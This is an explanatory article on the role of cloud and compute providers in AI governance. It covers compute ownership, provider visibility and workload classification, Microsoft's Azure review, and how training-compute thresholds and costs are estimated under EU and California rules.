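# The role of cloud and compute providers in AI governance

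## Compute providers and why regulators look to them

Compute providers run the data centres in which AI developers build and operate their models. *Compute* means processing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Governments that want to regulate advanced AI have therefore taken an interest in the providers as well as the developers. Providers know who is using large amounts of compute and what it costs, and they can cut off a customer's access.

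### Chips, data centres and the work they do

Building or running an AI model comes down to an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of it multiplication of large tables of numbers. An *accelerator* is a chip designed to do many of these operations at once. Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs are accelerators, and so are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks how many of these chips exist and where they go.)

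Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips, joined by fast network links in a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that by early 2025 the largest of these clusters held more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

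The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. *Training* builds a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. *Inference* runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024 research and training took the larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a rule that counts only the final training run of a released model covers less than half of the developer's computing.

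### Who rents to whom

The largest compute providers are called *hyperscalers*, a term that usually covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three biggest clouds. Their most important product for AI governance is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw computing capacity and run their own software on it. Meta has no cloud division. All four of the largest hyperscalers, including Meta, keep machines for their own AI labs and products, such as search and ad ranking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists these three uses (renting out, in-house labs, products) but does not specify which takes the most computing capacity.

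*Neoclouds* are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI, is one. Some neocloud capacity is resold. Microsoft, for example, rents machines from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. One company then signs up the customer while another runs the machines, so a law requiring a provider to check customers or stop a particular workload (a defined computing job, such as one training run) would have to specify which of the two it applies to.

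A few developers own their data centres. xAI owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX acquired it, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions work mostly on their parent companies' machines. But developers and compute providers are becoming harder to tell apart. SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Meta has signed deals to rent compute from Google and CoreWeave. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of its own TPUs in 2026, and in November Klein (2026) wrote in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers".

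Anthropic's Claude models are an example of how control is split between a data centre's owner and its user. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, including from a very large Amazon cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the machines there, controls the building, power and network, and could take the machines away. Anthropic decides what to run on them, writes the training code, picks the data and keeps the resulting weights, so Amazon has no say in what the model learns.

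A finished model can reach paying users by two routes. A subscriber to the Claude app deals with Anthropic, which runs the model on rented capacity. A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can buy access to Claude through Amazon, because the big clouds all host models from outside developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that on this second route the developer may have no operational control over the machines and may be unable to move them to research. Anthropic books all the revenue from these cloud sales, pays for the compute and also gives the cloud provider a share of the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute. A regulator who wanted to know which businesses use Claude would have to ask Anthropic about its direct customers and probably Amazon about those who buy through its cloud.

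Renting compute is expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

### Who owns the world's AI compute, and where it stands

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. Such figures go out of date quickly because, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*,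 the amount of new capacity that companies add each quarter is doubling every nine months.

Ownership is narrow and getting narrower. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter, most of it in its own TPUs. Use looks different from ownership, as Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 show:

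| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Main owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its machines between its lab, its products and its cloud customers. Still, the five medians add up to about 6 million, which is at most about two-fifths of the world total. Most AI compute is used for other work, and a rule aimed at frontier developers would not cover it.

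AI compute is even more concentrated geographically. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The European Union has less than 5%. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the single cluster at New Carlisle.

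In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to work out which governments could use compute to regulate AI. They checked the websites and customer menus of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each of 187 "cloud regions" (groups of linked data centres near a named city). Seventeen countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China, offered the A100 or H100, then the chips best suited to training, and make up the "Compute North". Another thirteen, the "Compute South", offered only the older V100, which is slow for training but adequate for inference. The rest of the world is a "Compute Desert", with no rentable AI chips from these companies. A government in the North could require an audit before anyone trains a model in its territory, and one in the South could decide which models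 may run there. A government in the Desert can do neither unless it is rich enough to build its own machines or has influence over a country that hosts them.

The idea is useful, but the map is crude because it counts regions and ignores how many chips each one holds. China therefore comes out ahead of the United States, with 27 regions against 22. The map also omits TPUs and private clusters. It places Finland in the Desert, although the country hosts a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD accelerators. The census is also three years old. It recorded no rentable AI chips in the United Arab Emirates, but when Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a new AI data centre in ten countries, they ranked the Emirates first, before allowing for the recent war in the region.

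A provider must obey the law of the country where its data centre stands and the law of its home country, which can apply abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, allows American law enforcement to obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between hosting an activity and being home to the firm behind it, and warn that neither by itself gives a government control. The European Union hosts few large AI clusters and is home to few of the firms behind them. Its main lever is access to its market, where developers want to sell.

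### Why compute attracts regulators

*Compute governance* means steering AI development by measuring, allocating or restricting compute. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists four features that make compute easier to govern than either.

Compute is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much power as a town. Outsiders can estimate the size of such a site. Epoch AI, for example, put the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Compute is also excludable, because suppliers can withhold physical chips. Renting makes exclusion easier, since a compute provider can end access at any time, while a company that has sold a chip cannot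 easily get it back. Compute is quantifiable in chips, hours and operations, so lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies. Finally, the supply is concentrated, most of all upstream of the providers, with Nvidia in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing and ASML of the Netherlands in the machines that print the most advanced chips. The provider layer is less concentrated, though five companies still account for 71% of it.

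These features let a government see who is developing what, direct compute towards projects it favours (for example, by giving university researchers cheap access), or enforce rules by cutting supply.

The same three authors acknowledge that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires, so a model that needs a giant cluster today will need a modest one later. They reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, for as long as extra compute keeps improving results. This holds for frontier models but does little to address the less capable ones that follow. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4, and a compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.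 Misusing a finished model can take even less compute. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues described in November 2026, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A job of that size would not stand out among those of a cloud company's other customers.

Regulation also carries dangers. Closer monitoring means more people handle commercial and personal secrets, and whoever controls large amounts of compute holds political power, which a government or a company could abuse. For this reason, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would confine the rules to very large users.

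### Four capacities, two roles

None of this yet explains why a cloud company should do the work, when the state could send inspectors or rely on what developers report. The US government began to hand some of it to cloud companies in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 set out to make them identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued for a much wider role. Their worry was that governments were writing rules for AI developers with no practical means of detecting a breach. Self-reporting was the main source of information, and developers had growing reasons to obscure the facts. Other industries offered a model. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse boarding to some. Banks do similar work against money laundering. A compute provider, which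 already stands between the developer and the machines, could act as the same kind of intermediary, in four capacities:

- As a securer, it protects models from theft, above all their weights, and guards large deployments on which other services depend.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about who used how much compute, so that the authorities can see national trends or trace a model to its makers after an incident.
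- As a verifier, it checks who a customer is and whether what the customer reported is true, for example that a training run stayed below a threshold.
- As an enforcer, it limits or refuses compute to a customer who breaks the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

The authors meant this to supplement the rules on developers. They thought it feasible with providers' existing tools, because a company that bills for machine time must track it, and its technical readings can indicate what type of job is running. They also conceded that a provider could not confirm finer details, such as which data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data. One country could not do it alone either, since developers might move to wherever oversight was lighter.

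In all four capacities, the provider helps to apply an existing rule. Providers are also a source of knowledge for the people who write the rules. Legislators may want to know what a record-keeping duty would cost, or whether a running job can safely be stopped, but much of that information is private. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten specialists, three of them from hyperscalers, none would or could say how many accelerators any given cloud region contains. Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, while officials elsewhere mostly have to ask providers for such information.

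The companies regulators turn to have interests of their own, because the largest compute providers also build or finance frontier models. Google trains Gemini and also rents machines to Anthropic, a competitor in which it holds a stake. Amazon and Microsoft have in-house labs and investments in outside developers. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that no developer could escape them by calling its use internal. A company that supplies its own compute would then be keeping records on itself.

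## What a provider can see of its customers' work

Compute providers gather a good deal of information about their customers to send accurate bills, catch fraud, repair failing machines and answer lawful requests from governments. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of six providers, ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to much smaller firms, and drew on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers knew a lot about who rented which machines, a fair amount about how hard those machines were working, and very little about the code and data on them.

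### Contracts, bills and reservations

An account contains the customer's name, address, payment details and tax number, and the time, IP address and device of each login. Customers supply most of this information and may get it wrong or lie, which is why governments have proposed stricter know-your-customer checks for anyone renting compute on a large scale.

Billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how many hours. The provider's systems produce these figures, so they are hard for a customer to falsify. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives the most computing the customer could have done. A regulator could not learn from these records whether the customer kept the chips busy, or whether it trained one large model or twenty small ones.

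Large customers also reserve capacity in advance, because the provider has to set aside machines that share a fast network. A reservation therefore gives the provider early notice of a big project. A frontier training run needs its accelerators on one fast network, while a finished model can run on machines spread over several cities. A large order on one fast network suggests that training is coming but doesn't prove it, because the developer could use the same cluster for inference.

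### Telemetry

*Telemetry* means the technical readings that a data centre collects about its machines. Providers measure power draw and the traffic between machines across a whole cluster to spot faults. Some also collect readings from each machine, such as how busy its accelerators are and how much memory they are using, to run their services more efficiently. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research using such data.

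A regulator could use telemetry to work out whether a customer used what it rented, and whether thousands of chips were working together on one job. The pattern of use over days and weeks can also help distinguish training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of research on data centres' power demand, compares training to a large industrial load, because thousands of accelerators run at or near their rated power for several days to several months. Demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits.

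### Code, data and model weights

A cloud provider stores and processes its customers' training data and model weights but normally does not look at them. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot inspect or keep this material, and that they design their services that way. Customers expect this privacy. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, an Atlantic Council brief on trust in cloud computing, counts protection from both excessive access by the provider and outside attackers as part of what makes a cloud trustworthy.

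How much the provider can see also depends on what the customer rents.

A customer that rents bare machines installs its own operating system and software. The provider still measures power and network traffic from outside, but it may need the customer's cooperation to get detailed readings from the accelerators.

On a managed platform, the provider's software starts each job, assigns machines to it and restarts it when something fails. Amazon offers such a service, which Anthropic uses for training and inference on a very large scale. Amazon's software has to track when each job starts, how many machines it occupies and when it ends, but it doesn't need information about the job's purpose.

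Customers using a hosted model send requests to a finished model instead of renting machines. Businesses do this when they use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The provider's systems hold the weights and process every prompt and answer, so the main barriers to reading them are contracts and company policy.

| Information | Bare machines | Managed platform | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
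| Customer's account and bill | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Power and network traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible, but many customers share the machines |
| Accelerator readings | Sometimes visible | Usually visible | Visible |
| Start, size and end of each job | Provider has to infer them | Visible | Visible for each request |
| Training code and data | Normally off limits | Normally off limits | The customer supplies none |
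| Prompts and answers | Normally off limits | Normally off limits | Provider's systems process them; contracts limit their use |

Frontier developers run their own training code on bare machines or managed clusters. Providers therefore see less of this training, the work that most concerns regulators, than of the everyday use of finished models.

### Telling training apart from other work

*Workload classification* means working out what type of job is running without reading its code. It matters because many proposed rules apply only to training, or treat training and inference differently.

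Training and inference leave different physical traces because they involve different calculations. In each step of training, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass) and then changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference uses only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it.

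Training also draws power in a regular cycle. In a large run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises during the calculation and drops during the exchange, and a meter on the whole building can detect the swing. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that shows the same difference. Chips in training reach their peak power together, which leaves an operator only about 3% spare power capacity to use for other machines, compared with about 21% for inference.

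Network traffic also helps a provider distinguish training from running a service for users. The machines in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with each other in regular patterns and very little with the internet, while a service exchanges data with its users all day. Scientific simulations are harder to tell from training because they can also keep many accelerators busy for long periods. A classifier needs examples of these simulations to learn the difference.

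Heim and colleagues set out how a provider could build and use a classifier:

1. List the hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model efficiently, and ignore all other jobs.
2. Run or simulate known jobs on those configurations, and label the resulting telemetry by type of job.
3. Write simple rules that separate the types, or train a machine-learning model to do so, and test the result on the collected data.
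4. Ask each large customer what it is running, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and follow up where the result is uncertain.

Some of the evidence on what providers can infer about their customers' work comes from a well-known 2022 MIT dataset, which contains telemetry from more than 3,000 jobs. Classifiers trained on it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such datasets themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than those of real customers.

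Three experiments from 2026 go further. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. It recorded each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

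They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each window by features such as its average power and how regularly the readings repeated. The classifier was a *random forest* of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines the trees' votes. They put all the windows from a given run in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not score well by recognising runs it had been trained on. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

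Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of the chip's own readings. The probe took ten million samples a second. Their 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work covered 17 language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognise because memory transfers limit its speed, so the arithmetic units do less work and the chip briefly draws noticeably less power.

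A probe like this matters more for checking a provider than for checking its customers. A provider monitoring a customer can usually rely on its own instruments. Large providers also train their own models, and a regulator monitoring a provider has to consider that the provider controls the software that reports the chip's readings. An inspector's own probe would avoid that problem, but someone would have to install and guard one on every machine inspected.

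A meter at the building's power supply would be far less intrusive, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether it would be enough. Training creates a rhythm in power use, but the rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A standard test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift. The paper therefore adapted a technique from sonar, where operators follow a faint tone as it changes pitch. This method found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with a meter that takes only two readings a second.

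### Where classifiers go wrong

Even with these accuracy figures, most of a provider's flags could be wrong if few customers misdeclare their jobs. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and 20 of them are really training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held for whole jobs, the provider would catch all or nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 30 genuine inference jobs, so three in five flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. This is one reason they filter by hardware first. A few dozen very large customers would produce few false alarms, and staff could follow up on each of them.

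The operator of a classifier can also choose how readily it flags a workload. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a provider would probably prefer to avoid flagging legitimate customers. So if a law required providers to classify workloads but did not set an error rate, providers would have reason to make their classifiers lenient.

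Checking more often produces more false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would wrongly flag a data centre about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by accumulating evidence over the day before raising an alarm. With this method, only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run set off a false alarm.

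Some innocent work resembles training. The tracker detects a regular schedule but cannot establish that a model is learning. Kimpson and colleagues list several ordinary causes of such a schedule, including servers dedicated to processing incoming prompts and large batches of inference that a company runs overnight or to evaluate a model. A chip's power management can also produce a rhythm. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known false signals for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves, but compiling one would require access to the site's hardware.

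Hardware is another source of error. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. When they trained on eight of their nine GPU models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% in every case. A provider would therefore need examples from a wide range of machines, but could probably start without examples from every new chip. Deliberately disguising training lowered detection rates in all three experiments, to below 50% in the worst cases, but usually made the training slower or less efficient.

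None of the three studies used recordings from a working frontier cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight working together. Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data centre, using a published model of training power and a model they had to build themselves for inference. The published model could not be tested closely against real sites because companies keep those measurements private. The largest providers could resolve much of this uncertainty with data they already hold.

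*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification depends on training and inference continuing to look different, and that the two may converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers, which is inference, but the job as a whole is training because the model's weights are then adjusted according to how good the answers were. Developers also get better results from trained models by giving them more computing time per question, so a rule that covers only training misses a growing part of what makes a system capable.

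### What stays hidden, and what customers could prove

Even with a perfect classifier, a provider could learn only the type of a job and, from billing records, its approximate size. It could not learn what data went into a model, which some rules depend on. Executive Order 14110, for example, contained a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Heim and colleagues suggest that having providers check developers' reports about such data might help, but a provider that saw only power and network readings would have little to check them against.

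Safety evaluations are equally hard for a provider to detect. A developer may have promised to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but the test looks to the provider like any other batch of inference. The purpose of a customer's work is even harder to determine, because the same protein model can help design a medicine or a toxin, and the difference may lie only in the user's intentions.

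*Confidential computing* reduces what a provider can see. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine could in principle then read it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected area of the hardware, called a *trusted execution environment*, which the rest of the machine cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer gets a signed statement from the chip of which software it has loaded. The chip signs with a key that the manufacturer built in, so the customer does not have to rely on the provider to confirm what is running. The provider can still see billing records and measure power use, but it has no practical way to inspect the code and data.

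The same signature could help a customer prove to a regulator that it followed a rule. Suppose a law banned certain datasets from training. The customer and the regulator could agree on a small program that compares every training file with a list of banned ones. The customer would run this program in the protected area together with its training code, and the chip would sign a statement of which programs ran and what the check found. The regulator would learn that no file on the list went into this run, and nothing else about the data. A customer could use the same method to prove that it ran a particular safety test on a particular set of weights.

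Heim and colleagues thought such proofs would be possible with further development, but that providers could not yet offer them. The signature confirms which program ran, so someone still has to check that the program does what the parties think it does. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A proof about one run doesn't show what the developer did on other machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed chip design, still at an early stage, that would address this last problem by accounting for all the computing a chip has done, so that its owner could show that the chip had *not* carried out some forbidden operation.

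### The privacy objection

Many customers would object to this monitoring even if it worked. Businesses and governments store secrets in the cloud because they believe the provider won't look at them. An AI developer may not want a provider that has its own AI lab to study when and at what scale the developer trains its models. Foreign customers also worry that the provider's home government might demand the records.

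Rahman and Tajdari reply that their classifier uses readings such as power and temperature, without access to the weights, the training data or the customer's code. Heim and colleagues would limit the intrusion further by monitoring only the largest users, giving governments aggregate figures where those are enough, and leaving detailed records with the provider unless an investigation requires them.

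The reply is convincing for readings taken once a second, but not for every physical measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. Their own probe takes ten million samples a second, far more than a classifier needs, since accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256. A law could therefore limit how often an inspector may take readings with little loss of accuracy. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical readings from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data, so lawmakers would have to decide separately whether to allow each kind of reading.

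### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out how a customer was using its cloud without breaking its promise not to read the customer's data. The case mainly concerned stored phone calls and involved no frontier training, but Microsoft faced the same limits a provider would face in checking on such training.

After employee protests and press reports that the Israeli military was using its technology to target civilians in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm. It said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence of harm to people or of a breach of its terms. The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

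On 6 August *The Guardian* published a much more specific allegation, in a joint investigation with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a customised and segregated area of Azure, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sources in the unit said the authorities had used the recordings to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft's terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company opened a new review under the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

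Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September that the reviewers had examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's files (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He attributed this to the company's privacy commitments and did not mention any technical barrier. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian* report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

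A provider can tell from its usage records how much storage a customer uses and in which country. Those records don't reveal what the files contain, so Microsoft had to rely on other people to find out whether they were recordings of civilians' phone calls. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access. The earlier review had also used documents and interviews but had found nothing. The second review most likely got further because its team had a precise allegation to check, one that named a unit and described a use.

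Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The effect on the surveillance is uncertain. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

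The Decoder reported that the review ended in June 2026 with the same findings as in September, and that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs contracts for national security work, according to The National (2026). Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reported that the company also promised employees new ways to raise concerns, including anonymously.

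## Measuring compute and what it costs

Several AI laws apply only to models above a certain size, which lawmakers have measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the cost of training, or both. A regulator can measure neither directly. The compute provider knows how many machines a developer rented and at what price, while the developer knows what the machines were doing.

The usual unit of compute is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Manufacturers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

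### Two ways to count operations

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, has a compute threshold, and in July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how developers should estimate their totals. One method starts from the hardware:

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

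The other method starts from the model's architecture:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, for a total of about six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The Commission recommends this shortcut only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so counting all of them would greatly overestimate the compute.

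The provider has most of the inputs to the hardware formula. Its bills record the chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to establish, because data centre software often reports only how busy a chip is, and a chip can show as fully busy while it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Heim and colleagues suggest better evidence, such as the counters on a chip that record executed instructions, the flow of data to and from its memory, or its power draw. Power is the easiest of these to measure from outside, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Normally only the developer knows the numbers of parameters and tokens, which are the inputs to the architecture formula.

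A regulator with both sets of inputs could check one against the other. Suppose a developer reports a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider's bills show 70 million H100-hours. At full speed, those chips could have done 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the reported run accounts for only 24% of their capacity. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one example, and the Commission assumed 50%. The gap would justify asking the developer about it but wouldn't prove a lie, because failed runs and experiments could account for the difference. An implied utilisation above 100% would mean one of the reports was wrong or some of the training happened elsewhere.

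Neither formula specifies which operations count as training a model. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has an existing model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes safety testing, exploratory research, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. Writing practice examples and testing would both look like inference to a provider, so it can give an upper limit for the total, but the developer has to say how much of it counts.

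The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions. A developer could honestly report 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25, the Act's main threshold.

### From operations to dollars

Suppose a developer rents H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. At 40% utilisation, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

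1. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
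| 40% | $105 million | $140 million | $211 million |
| 50% | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |

The same number of operations can cost $84 million or more than three times as much, depending on two figures that outsiders rarely know. Number precision can also halve the cost, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would reach 10^26 operations for about $70 million.

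Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the hardware formula, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and roughly 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. An error of that size could make a customer appear to be above a threshold when it is below it, or the reverse.

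These figures cover only the final run and leave out salaries, data and experiments.

### Where the legal lines stand

The EU has two compute thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the EU presumes that a model that can generate text, images or video is "general-purpose", which gives its developer duties such as documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

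In the EU, compute determines which developers the regulator looks at first, but other evidence can change the outcome. A developer above the compute threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities don't create the presumed systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing that risk, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

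*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report serious safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

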